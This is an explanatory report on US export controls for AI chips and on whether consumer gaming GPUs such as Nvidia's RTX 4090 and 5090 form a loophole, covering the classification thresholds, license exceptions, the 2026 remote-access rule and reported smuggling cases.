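# Consumer and gaming GPUs as a loophole in AI chip controls

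## What gaming cards are and why AI chip controls treat them separately

A gaming card is a graphics card sold to the public for personal computers. Its main chip is a graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, the largest maker, sells its gaming cards under the GeForce name, and its strongest recent models are the RTX 4090 of 2022 and the RTX 5090 of 2025. Nvidia also sells data center chips, such as the H100, for servers that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the strongest data center chips to China and several other countries. It treats gaming cards more leniently, although the best can run many of the same AI models and train smaller ones.

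### Why one chip serves both games and AI

A game's scene is a mesh of triangles. To draw a frame, the GPU multiplies the coordinates of every triangle's corners by a matrix, a small grid of numbers that turns and shifts the scene to fit the player's viewpoint. It then calculates each pixel's color. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, and a fast game redraws them 60 or more times a second. Almost none of these calculations depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at once. The RTX 4090 has 16,384 such units.

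Neural networks, the programs behind current AI models, also consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned values called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs needs about 67 million multiplications for each list, and nearly all of them can run at once.

Training finds the model's weights. The developer runs examples through the network, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this many times. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A large training run uses many chips on a single job for weeks or months, while inference often splits into small, independent jobs.

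Since 2018 Nvidia has also put tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in one step, into its gaming cards. Nvidia first built them for data center chips, but games now use them, mainly to run a neural network that sharpens low-resolution frames. A maker therefore cannot remove the AI hardware from a gaming card without losing a feature that players pay for.

### How a gaming card differs from a data center chip

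The table compares the RTX 5090 with the version of the H100 that Nvidia sells for large servers.

| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.79 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |
| Link to other chips | PCIe slot, about 128 GB per second | NVLink, 900 GB per second |
| Cooling | Fans on the card, for a desktop case | Server airflow or liquid |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | Roughly $25,000 to $40,000 in 2023 |

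A GPU's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, so it needs two H100s or five RTX 5090s. Developers can shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, but this somewhat reduces its quality.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory, and it often limits the speed of inference. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and when it serves a single user, the chip has to read all the model's weights once for every token. The maximum speed is therefore the bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. For a 14 GB model, that is about 128 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 and about 239 on an H100. The H100, a data center chip, costs more than ten times as much but is less than twice as fast at this task.

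The gap is wider in the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips working on the same job. In a common form of training, each chip calculates corrections to the weights from its own share of the examples, and the chips must pool those corrections before the next step. Moving 14 GB of corrections in one direction takes about 0.03 seconds over the H100's links and at least 0.2 seconds through a PCIe slot, the standard socket for add-in cards in a PC. This delay recurs at every step unless engineers can keep the chips computing during the transfer. Nvidia used to fit a faster connector to some gaming cards, including the RTX 3090, but dropped it with the RTX 4090.

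Many gaming cards are also hard to use in servers because of their shape and cooling. They are three slots thick and blow hot air into a roomy desktop case, whereas a server packs up to eight GPUs close together and pushes air straight through them.

The software license also differs. Under Nvidia's driver license, GeForce software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", but another Nvidia license text for the same software makes an exception for blockchain processing. These are contract terms, so a company that ignores them risks losing its right to use the software but does not break export law by doing so.

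High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data center GPUs and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The study also noted that GPU makers have a commercial reason to keep gaming cards poor at large AI jobs, since a company that can manage with cheap cards will not buy expensive ones. Nvidia has already artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. Yet the study judged that the remaining obstacles, such as drivers, card shape and missing warranty support, were manageable with a substantial engineering effort.

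### US controls since October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring a government license for each shipment of the most powerful AI chips to China, citing military modernization, weapons design and surveillance. At first, the rule covered only chips that had both high speed and fast links to other chips. Gaming cards lacked the fast links, so the RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month, was not covered. Nvidia also kept selling data center chips in China by making two versions with slower links, the A800 and H800.

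The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route a year later. Its press release of October 17, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), announced that the controls would drop link speed and add a new measure, computing power per unit of chip area. Without the link-speed test, a purely technical definition would also cover fast gaming cards, so BIS had to decide explicitly how to treat them.

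The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" as long as they stay below a set speed. For the few gaming chips above that speed, BIS created a license exception. An exporter who wants to ship them to China notifies BIS, and the government has 25 days to decide whether the shipment may go ahead or needs a license.

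Nvidia (2023) told investors on the same day that the new licensing requirement covered the RTX 4090 along with the A100 and H100. Within a week, the government made the rule take effect early for fast products designed or marketed for data centers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia named five such products, and the RTX 4090 was not one of them.

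Policy has since moved in both directions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and that the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licenses to export Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and weaker chips to China. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects the change to President Trump's December 2025 offer to allow such sales to approved customers in return for 25% of the revenue. In November 2026 BIS tightened its rules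 on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. These changes affect gaming cards indirectly, because a Chinese company that can lawfully buy an H200, or rent one abroad, has less reason to collect RTX 5090s.

### What hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant to add

An export license governs the sale of a chip, but after the sale the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends on inspections, tips and trade records to learn where the chip went. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip, its firmware or its board that helps to verify or limit where or how someone uses the chip. With one such feature, location verification, the chip sends signed replies to servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Another type would cap the number of chips that can work on one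 job. In its 2023 rule, BIS asked industry for designs of this second type and raised the possibility of exempting chips that had them.

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require controlled AI chips to have location verification and exporters to report credible evidence that chips have been diverted to forbidden buyers or countries. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), presents both sides of the debate. Supporters expect the checks to give investigators leads with little burden on users. Critics reply that a state that controls its own networks can fake the signals, and that a chip's location reveals little about its use, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The draft that CSIS describes excludes consumer hardware, so gaming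 cards hardly figure in this debate.

### Why regulators did not simply ban the cards

People buy tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly for games and other everyday work on a PC, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) framed its controls to leave that kind of trade alone. In reply to comments on the 2022 controls, BIS wrote that it aimed to restrict trade where security required it "while not impairing trade for civil applications". Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told reporters that the "vast majority of semiconductors will remain unrestricted", according to the Associated Press. Export Compliance Daily described an exemption for chips in games, phones, electric vehicles and laptops that the administration did not consider a security risk.

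A control based on speed alone would also cover more gaming cards over time, because chips get faster with each generation while the legal threshold stays the same. It would start with the most expensive card and eventually cover ordinary ones. BIS said the exemption for slower gaming chips was meant to prevent this.

One industry commenter on the 2022 controls argued that American companies put their Chinese revenue back into research, which keeps them ahead of Chinese rivals. Another objected to limits on the sale of consumer technologies around the world. Gaming brought in about $9 billion of Nvidia's $27 billion in revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, though only part of the gaming revenue came from China. BIS replied to the commenters that it takes economic concerns into account but that they cannot deter it from protecting national security. Lost revenue alone is therefore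 a weak explanation for the exemption, but it is a stronger one when combined with the low risk that a single card poses.

That risk is low. BIS worries about the training of large-scale AI systems, which takes thousands of chips or more, and a student's single RTX 5090 contributes nothing to that. But in the same rule, BIS added a measure of computing power per unit of chip area to prevent buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would equal the restricted ones. A buyer could try the same thing with gaming cards. Their slow interconnect makes them work less well together, which is a fair reason to treat them differently, but the size of that disadvantage needs to be measured.

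### The loophole argument

People who call gaming cards a loophole in the AI chip controls rely on four claims, though they seldom separate them:

1. Gaming cards escape some of the controls that apply to data center chips.
2. A determined buyer can gather them in large numbers.
3. In those numbers, they can do AI work that matters.
4. No acceptable measure stops this.

The argument depends on all four claims. A legal exemption does little harm if nobody can collect enough cards to profit from it, or if the collected cards cannot do useful work together. The sections below test the claims separately because each needs different evidence. Legal text and the specifications of particular models help show whether the cards escape control. Trade records, court cases and market reports help show how many a buyer could gather, while benchmarks and estimates of total computing power help show what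 the cards can do. The last claim depends on whether anyone can design a measure that works without imposing too great a burden.

IAPS defends versions of the first three claims but qualifies the third. It expects a large stockpile to support significant AI capabilities, though not frontier ones. It rejects the fourth claim and recommends, among other things, that BIS deny the license exception to companies on its restricted list and require sellers to vet buyers more thoroughly.

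The argument depends on what "matters" and "acceptable" mean. "Matters" can mean training a model that rivals the world's best, training a smaller one for a military or surveillance task, or running a model that someone else has published. Gaming cards may well be good enough for some of these and useless for others. "Acceptable" is a judgment about how much burden a control should impose. The United States could ban exports of all fast gaming cards, which would end lawful exports but not smuggling. The dispute is over how much a milder measure would reduce the flow of cards, and how much of the burden would fall on people who only want to play games.

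## How to tell whether a card is controlled

The first claim in the loophole argument is that gaming cards escape some of the controls on data center chips, which is true of only some cards. An RTX 5090 needs US government clearance to go to China, but an RTX 5090 D V2, which Nvidia makes for the Chinese market, does not. You can usually tell whether a card is controlled from its specifications, though one of the limits does not appear in any published regulation.

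The controls are part of the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalog of products that may need an export license. Entry 3A090 covers fast processors, and entry 4A090 covers cards and computers that contain one. Some of these products are classified under other entries, for example because they encrypt data, and their classification numbers then have the suffix ".z". A graphics card's classification number can therefore vary, but whether the card is controlled depends on its chip.

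### Speed and density

An exporter starts by calculating total processing performance (TPP), the legal measure of speed:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as on most specification sheets. Many chips can work with numbers of several bit lengths, in which case the exporter uses the length that gives the highest result.

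Nvidia advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second, for the RTX 5090. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the tensor cores skip half of the multiplications because developers have set two of every four weights to zero. The regulation doesn't count this speedup, so the exporter halves the figure to 1,676. These operations use 4-bit numbers, so the exporter multiplies 1,676 by 4 to get a TPP of 6,704. The card's 8-bit and 16-bit speeds, 838 and 419 trillion operations per second, give the same TPP because the speed halves each time the bit length doubles.

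Advertised figures are a poor guide for comparing cards across generations. Nvidia advertises 1,321 AI TOPS for the RTX 4090, but that figure is for 8-bit numbers, so the card's TPP is 660.6 × 8, or 5,285. The RTX 5090's advertised figure is two and a half times the RTX 4090's, but its TPP is only 27% higher. Real AI jobs always run slower than both the advertised speed and the speed used to calculate TPP.

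The exporter then divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimeters to get performance density. The RTX 4090's chip measures 608.5 square millimeters, so its density is 8.7. The A100, the data center chip that BIS had in mind in 2022, has a density of about 6.0 because its older manufacturing process fits fewer circuits into the same area.

### The marketing test

The limits that apply depend on whether the product is "designed or marketed" for data centers.

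| | Designed or marketed for data centers | Not designed or marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter tier (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | TPP of 4,800 or more |
| Milder tier (3A090.b) | TPP of 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 up to 5.92 | Does not apply |

A gaming card below 4,800 TPP is therefore outside the entry, whatever its density. The RTX 4070, a $599 card from 2023, has a TPP of about 1,860 and a density of about 6.3. If Nvidia sold it for servers, it would fall into the stricter tier, along with the H100.

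BIS has no formula for "designed or marketed", so an exporter has to look at the maker's product pages, the cooling, the warranty and similar evidence. Nvidia's GeForce driver license bans data center use, which helps Nvidia because a company can hardly be marketing a card for a use its own license forbids. Read plainly, the "or" means that a product must be neither designed nor marketed for data centers to be exempt, so a maker that advertises the same card for desktops and servers loses the exemption for that card.

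The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof for some chips. It added a note to the stricter tier, aimed at the factories that make and package chips. Morrison Foerster explain that a factory must now presume that certain advanced chips belong in that tier and are for data centers, unless the designer has approved or authorized status or the factory can rebut the presumption in another way. The note matters little for Nvidia's cards, but the presumption would be harder to overcome for a gaming card from an unknown Chinese designer.

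### The unpublished bandwidth limit

A card can pass the speed test and still need a license because of its memory. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to get licenses before shipping China the H20, a data center chip made for that market. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

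BIS set bandwidth thresholds under its power in the export regulations to inform a company individually that a product needs a license. It sends these notices as letters and does not have to publish them. The thresholds became known because Intel, which had received similar instructions, passed them on to its Chinese customers: at least 1,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB per second of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB per second of the two combined.

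These figures do not appear in entry 3A090, so a small reseller who read only the published rules would not find them. A letter binds the company that receives it. The evidence that the same numbers apply to Nvidia's gaming cards is indirect, but Nvidia's later products fit them closely. The RTX 5090 D V2 has a bandwidth of 1,344 GB per second, and press reports gave 1,398 GB per second for a server card that Nvidia designed for China in 2025.

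### License exceptions

If a card is controlled, the exporter can look for a license exception before applying for a license. For gaming cards, the relevant exception is the 2023 notification procedure, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security split it in two. NAC still requires notice, while Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) allows certain other shipments without it.

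The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, makes the NAC exception available for exports to Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The exception also covers companies with headquarters or a parent there, wherever they operate. It excludes products that are both for data centers and in the stricter tier. An RTX 4090 qualifies because it is in the stricter tier but is not a data center product. An H100 does not qualify because it meets both conditions.

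For cards below 4,800 TPP, the marketing test determines whether the controls apply at all. For cards above 4,800, it determines whether the exporter can use NAC or must apply for a license.

BIS's rule of November 2026 formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had revised NAC and ACA, according to Hogan Lovells. NAC is older than the Diffusion Rule, so the rescission removes the revisions but leaves the exception in place, and gaming cards should still qualify on the earlier terms. But the new rule also amends the part of the regulations that contains the license exceptions, so an exporter should check the current wording before relying on a copy from 2024 or 2025.

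NAC is also of little use for a card that exceeds the bandwidth limit, because a letter from BIS imposes a separate license requirement that an exception to the general controls does not normally remove. Nvidia would have to apply for a license for the RTX 5090, which has a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second.

The RTX 5090's chances of export approval have improved on paper. In January, BIS introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second (Federal Register, 2026), and the card is far below both limits. However, the conditions are demanding for a consumer product. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers, and the final recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. A cloud company can do this screening, but the requirement makes little sense for a shop selling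 cards to gamers, which has no remote users.

### Five cards compared

The table applies these steps to Nvidia's two strongest gaming cards and their China variants, using Nvidia's specifications. The last column assumes that Nvidia itself ships the card to an ordinary buyer in China and that the bandwidth limit is the one Intel described.

| Card | TPP | Performance density | Memory | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Result |
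|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 | Controlled; NAC possible |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 24 GB | 1,008 | No license needed |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 32 GB | 1,792 | Controlled; license needed |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 GB | 1,792 | Passes on speed; license needed for bandwidth |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 24 GB | 1,344 | No license needed |

All three China variants have densities above 5.92, which would put them in the stricter tier if they were data center products. Selling them without a license therefore depends on the marketing test as well as on their reduced speed. Even when a product needs no license, separate rules forbid sales to listed companies and to military users in China.

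### From the RTX 4090 to the 5090 D V2

The 4,800 threshold is older than the control on the RTX 4090. BIS's first rule, in October 2022, used it only for chips that could also exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips. The RTX 4090 exceeded the threshold, but its PCIe slot carries about 64 GB per second. When BIS dropped the bandwidth requirement a year later, the card's speed alone, 10% over the threshold, was enough to make it controlled.

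The RTX 4090 was a consumer product, but Nvidia correctly told investors that it needed a license. The exemption for consumer chips stopped at 4,800 TPP, and the RTX 4090 was the only gaming card on the market above that limit. Many people at first believed that the card was exempt. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, accurately described "an exemption that will permit the export of chips for consumer applications", and officials spoke to reporters in similar terms. The earlier start date for data center products added to the confusion, because Nvidia could keep shipping the RTX 4090 until November 17.

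Nvidia responded in December 2023 with the RTX 4090 D. It kept the clock speed and memory but switched off about 11% of the chip's arithmetic units, which brought TPP down to 98% of the limit.

Nvidia took a different approach with the RTX 5090 D of January 2025. The card has the same 21,760 arithmetic units and clock speed as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia rates it at 2,375 AI TOPS instead of 3,352. Nvidia must therefore have slowed the tensor cores specifically, so AI users lose 29% of the theoretical speed while gamers lose very little. The TPP of 4,750 is calculated from the advertised 4-bit speed and is correct only if Nvidia reduced the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds in the same proportion, because the highest result counts under the law. If the 16-bit speed had stayed at the RTX 5090's level, the card would still have a TPP of 6,704.

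Three months later the bandwidth limit came, and the RTX 5090 D exceeded it. In August 2025 Nvidia released the V2, which has the same processing speed but a quarter less bandwidth. It also has a quarter less memory. No known rule limits a gaming card's memory size, but Nvidia lowered the bandwidth by removing memory chips. The RTX 5090 has 16 chips of 2 GB each, and each chip has its own connection to the processor. Removing four chips reduces bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 GB per second and memory from 32 to 24 GB.

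Nvidia could have kept all 16 memory chips and run them about 22% slower, for a 32 GB card with bandwidth just below 1,400 GB per second, though using fewer chips is presumably cheaper. It could also have put 3 GB chips on the 12 connections, for a 36 GB card.

The V2 is noticeably worse for AI users. A 14 GB model can produce at most 96 tokens per second on it, compared with 128 on the RTX 5090 or the original 5090 D. Larger models may no longer fit on one card.

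### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the term. Two of its measures matter for gaming cards.

The first rule adds a license requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores the earlier license requirements for three groups of countries that include China.

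Under this measure, a card below 4,800 TPP can still go to a distributor in Singapore without a license if it was not designed or marketed for data centers. The measure covers the RTX 4090 and 5090, and whether they need a license largely depends on a related exception, ACA. If ACA extends to the five countries, ordinary shipments of gaming cards can continue without a license or a notice; otherwise, a Singaporean wholesaler needs a license for every consignment of RTX 5090s.

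The second measure applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A company now needs a license to supply covered chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country in the group. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable.

This closes a large gap. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing cloud computing. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully import.

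Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of the individual chips. Dividing the limit by each card's TPP gives the number at which a data center crosses it:

| Chip | Number needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|
| H100 | 758 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,790 |
| RTX 4090 | 2,271 |

At launch prices, 1,790 RTX 5090s cost about $3.6 million. The 758 H100s would have cost roughly $19 million to $30 million in 2023. An operator that uses gaming cards therefore reaches the limit after spending much less, even though these cards work together less well.

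Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them, so dividing the cards among such buildings does not avoid it. The limit also applies if the use changes after the sale. For example, if a Malaysian company buys 2,000 RTX 5090s for local customers and later rents them all to a Chinese developer, it then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that already exceeded the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, are exempt.

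Cards below 4,800 TPP do not trigger the rule. It covers products classified under certain entries, mainly 3A090 and 4A090, and a slower gaming card falls under neither. An operator could fill a data center in Malaysia with 5,000 RTX 5090 D V2s and rent them all to one Chinese company. The cards would total 23.75 million TPP, almost twice the limit, but no supplier would need a license under this rule.

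The rule is less clear for data centers that mix controlled and uncontrolled cards. In a data center with 1,500 RTX 5090s and 500 RTX 5090 D V2s, the RTX 5090s alone total 10.1 million TPP, which is within the limit, but all the cards together total 12.4 million, which is over it. Under BIS's license application instructions, as published by CustomsMobile, applicants add up the TPP of each chip in the export item, with reference to the technical notes of entry 3A090. That suggests that only controlled chips count. But the instructions are for application forms, and BIS's stated concern in the new rule is the total volume of computing power. A cautious operator would count every card until BIS clarifies this. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

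### Hard cases for the marketing test

Workstation cards are graphics cards for professionals such as engineers and film editors. They often have the same chip as a gaming card, but with more memory and a cooler that lets several cards sit side by side, so they are also suitable for servers.

Nvidia's RTX A6000 and A40, both from 2020, show how much a card's marketing can matter. Both have the same type of chip and 48 GB of memory, but Nvidia sells the A6000 for workstations and the A40 for data centers. The A6000 is slightly faster, with a TPP of about 2,480 against 2,395, and both have a density just under 4. Yet the A40 is in the milder tier of controls, while the A6000 is not controlled at all. Server builders have nevertheless offered machines full of A6000s for years. It is unclear from the rule's wording whether their advertising counts as marketing the card for data centers, or only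 Nvidia's does.

The workstation and server editions of the 2025 RTX PRO 6000 use the same type of chip and have a TPP of about 8,000. Both are controlled because their TPP is above 4,800, but only the workstation edition can qualify for the NAC license exception. The workstation or server label matters less here because the bandwidth limit means Nvidia would need a license for either edition.

Small desktop AI computers raise a different problem because they are built for AI but used at a desk. Nvidia's DGX Spark has a TPP of about 2,000 and 128 GB of memory, and it plugs into an ordinary wall socket. The case for controlling it is that it shares the DGX name with Nvidia's data center systems and has a fast network port for joining two units. The case for exempting it is stronger, since Nvidia advertises it to developers and students for use at a desk, and nothing in the test refers to AI.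 If BIS decided otherwise, the chip would fall in the stricter tier if its area were below about 338 square millimeters, and in the milder tier from there to 625.

The larger DGX Station puts a current data center chip into a desktop case. The chip's TPP is in the tens of thousands, so it is controlled in any event. To use NAC, an exporter would have to argue that the product is the computer, which Nvidia markets for desktop use, rather than the chip, which Nvidia designed for servers. BIS would have good reason to reject that argument, because otherwise exporters could change a chip's legal status by putting it in a different case.

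A seller can also change how a card is classified after it leaves Nvidia. If a workshop fits an RTX 4090 D with a server-style cooler and advertises it for AI servers, the result looks like a product designed and marketed for data centers. Its TPP of 4,707 and density of 7.7 would then put it in the stricter tier. Nvidia's original sale would still have been lawful, and BIS would have to find and pursue the workshop, which would probably be in China.

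### Whether marketing should count

The history of Nvidia's China products is a good argument for the marketing test. Each technical limit has led to a product just inside it. The first rule measured the speed of links between chips, so the A800 and H800 had slower links. The RTX 4090 D reached 98% of the limit on total processing performance (TPP) and the 5090 D reached 99%, while the 5090 D V2 has 96% of the permitted bandwidth. The marketing test's vagueness makes it harder to exploit, because a company can design a chip to reach 4,799 TPP but can't calculate how much server advertising the rule allows.

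The test also lets BIS set strict limits on data center chips without restricting ordinary PCs. If the data center limits applied to every product, they would cover the RTX 5070, which launched at $549 and has a TPP of about 1,980. Only cards at about the level of the RTX 5060 Ti and below would remain uncontrolled. That would affect a large part of the gaming market to control cards that few AI developers want.

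One argument for a purely technical threshold is that marketing doesn't change what a card can do. An RTX 4090 D has 94% of the A100's total processing performance (TPP), and a buyer who puts a thousand of them in a warehouse has a data center, even if the cards were sold for gaming. Manufacturers also write their own marketing, so they control part of the evidence used to classify their cards. Vague rules hurt honest exporters too, especially small ones without lawyers, while a technical test only requires multiplying two numbers. Bills that would require chip tracking use the same marketing-based distinction and would inherit its uncertainty.

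A technical limit can still work when chipmakers redesign their cards to meet it. Nvidia complied with the control by slowing the RTX 5090 D's tensor cores by 29%, so Chinese buyers got a slower card. A redesign defeats the purpose only if the limit measures something that matters little for the work BIS wants to prevent, or if it is set too high. The limit that the A800 met measured the wrong thing, since the card kept the A100's full processing speed. The limit that the 5090 D V2 meets may be too high.

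Combining the two methods therefore makes more sense than choosing between them, and the current rule already does. The marketing test protects cheap cards, and the 4,800 TPP threshold keeps that protection from extending to the fastest ones. BIS could tighten the rule without changing the marketing test by lowering the threshold to 4,000 TPP, which would cover all three China variants but still leave out the RTX 5080, at about 3,600 TPP.

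A threshold of 4,000 would not last long. The RTX 5080 scores about 15% higher than its predecessor, the RTX 4080, on the performance measure the rules use, and a similar gain would put its successor at about 4,160. BIS would then have to raise the threshold again or start restricting a more widely sold class of card. Nvidia would probably offer China a new variant just below 4,000, about 16% slower than the V2.

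## How gaming cards reach AI users in China

The loophole argument also depends on whether a determined buyer can get gaming cards in large numbers, and Chinese AI companies already have. They buy cards that the United States lets Nvidia sell in China, use cards imported before the controls tightened, and buy controlled cards from smugglers. Lawful purchases appear to be by far the largest source. Smuggling is the best documented because it is the only one that leads to court cases.

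### Lawful sales

Chinese technology companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in one year to make up for a shortage of AI computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, an October 2026 article based on Financial Times reporting. The cards complied with US export rules. The figure is rough because it comes from industry insiders, not customs records or Nvidia's accounts, and combines gaming and workstation cards. Even if it is twice the true number, AI companies lawfully bought half a million cards.

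Some workstation cards stay within the limits and still have a lot of memory. Nvidia's RTX PRO 5000 has 48 GB, twice as much as the RTX 5090 D V2, the gaming card Nvidia made for China, and the same bandwidth of 1,344 GB per second. Nvidia advertises 2,064 AI TOPS for the workstation card, which gives a TPP of about 4,130. That is below the 4,800 threshold, and the bandwidth is below the limit that Intel described. Nvidia can therefore ship the card to an ordinary Chinese buyer without a license, as long as it is not designed or marketed for data centers. A developer who needs memory more than speed would do better with the RTX PRO 5000 than with the RTX 5090 D V2.

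The United States allows Nvidia to export the 5090 D V2 to China, but *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) noted in June that China has refused import permits for it. If the refusal still holds, Chinese buyers have to rely on V2s already in the country or ones that traders bring in without a permit. These traders break Chinese rules but not American ones, unless the buyer is on a US restricted list, so US investigators would usually have no case.

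The refusal is compatible with the million purchases, because companies may have bought many V2s before it, and the total also includes workstation cards and probably slower gaming models. Supply has tightened since then. In November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that cards within the US limits were running short in China. Nvidia can still lawfully sell workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 5000 there, but a company that wants thousands of them may not find them.

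### Cards imported before the restrictions

Nvidia could sell the RTX 4090 in China without a license from its launch in October 2022 until November 17, 2023. Chinese companies that bought cards then can keep using them without breaking US law. China also has a smaller stock of RTX 5090 Ds, which Nvidia could ship from January 2025 until the bandwidth limit came in April. Older cards such as the RTX 3090, with a TPP of about 2,270, never reached the threshold.

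The evidence for this older stock is thin. Nvidia does not publish sales by model and country, so outsiders cannot count the RTX 4090s that entered China in those thirteen months. For its investigation *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the American PC hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus found a pile of now-controlled GPUs in Hong Kong and met a professor who was keen to stress that they were "legally obtained". This direct evidence confirms that such stock exists and that people outside gaming hold some of it, but one professor's collection cannot be used to estimate the total.

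The stock of lawfully imported cards cannot grow, and it shrinks as cards fail, though repair shops slow the decline by salvaging chips from broken ones. This stock also makes enforcement harder, because an RTX 4090 imported lawfully in early 2023 looks the same as one smuggled in a year later. An investigator who finds a warehouse of RTX 4090s in Shenzhen would need serial numbers and sales records to tell which cards were imported illegally.

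### Diversion of controlled cards

Smuggling cases usually start with an ordinary-looking sale. A company in the United States buys hardware for a stated customer in a country where the sale needs no license, and someone then sends it on to China. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, a December 2026 EconoTimes article, compares five prosecutions and describes relabeled goods, transit points in Southeast Asia and companies that appeared legitimate.

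In August 2025 federal authorities in California arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a company called ALX Solutions. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* puts the value of the chips they allegedly exported between October 2022 and July 2025 at "tens of millions" of dollars. Investigators counted at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Firms in Hong Kong and China paid ALX for the goods, including one payment of $1 million in January 2024, while the freight companies paid nothing. This mismatch is part of the evidence that the goods were bound for China.

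A shipment in this case that US customs officers checked in December 2024 included both H100s and RTX 4090 gaming cards, according to court documents cited in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. Neither the Justice Department nor the BBC gives the number of each. Data center hardware probably makes up most of the value in the case, since a single 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million involved Super Micro Computer, a server maker. The RTX 4090 needed a license only from November 2023, so any that ALX sent to China in its first year would not have broken the chip controls.

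Prosecutors charged both defendants with violating the Export Control Reform Act, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The defendants entered no pleas at their first hearing, and the court scheduled their arraignment for September 11, 2025. The Department of Justice last updated its account of the case that November and did not report a plea or verdict.

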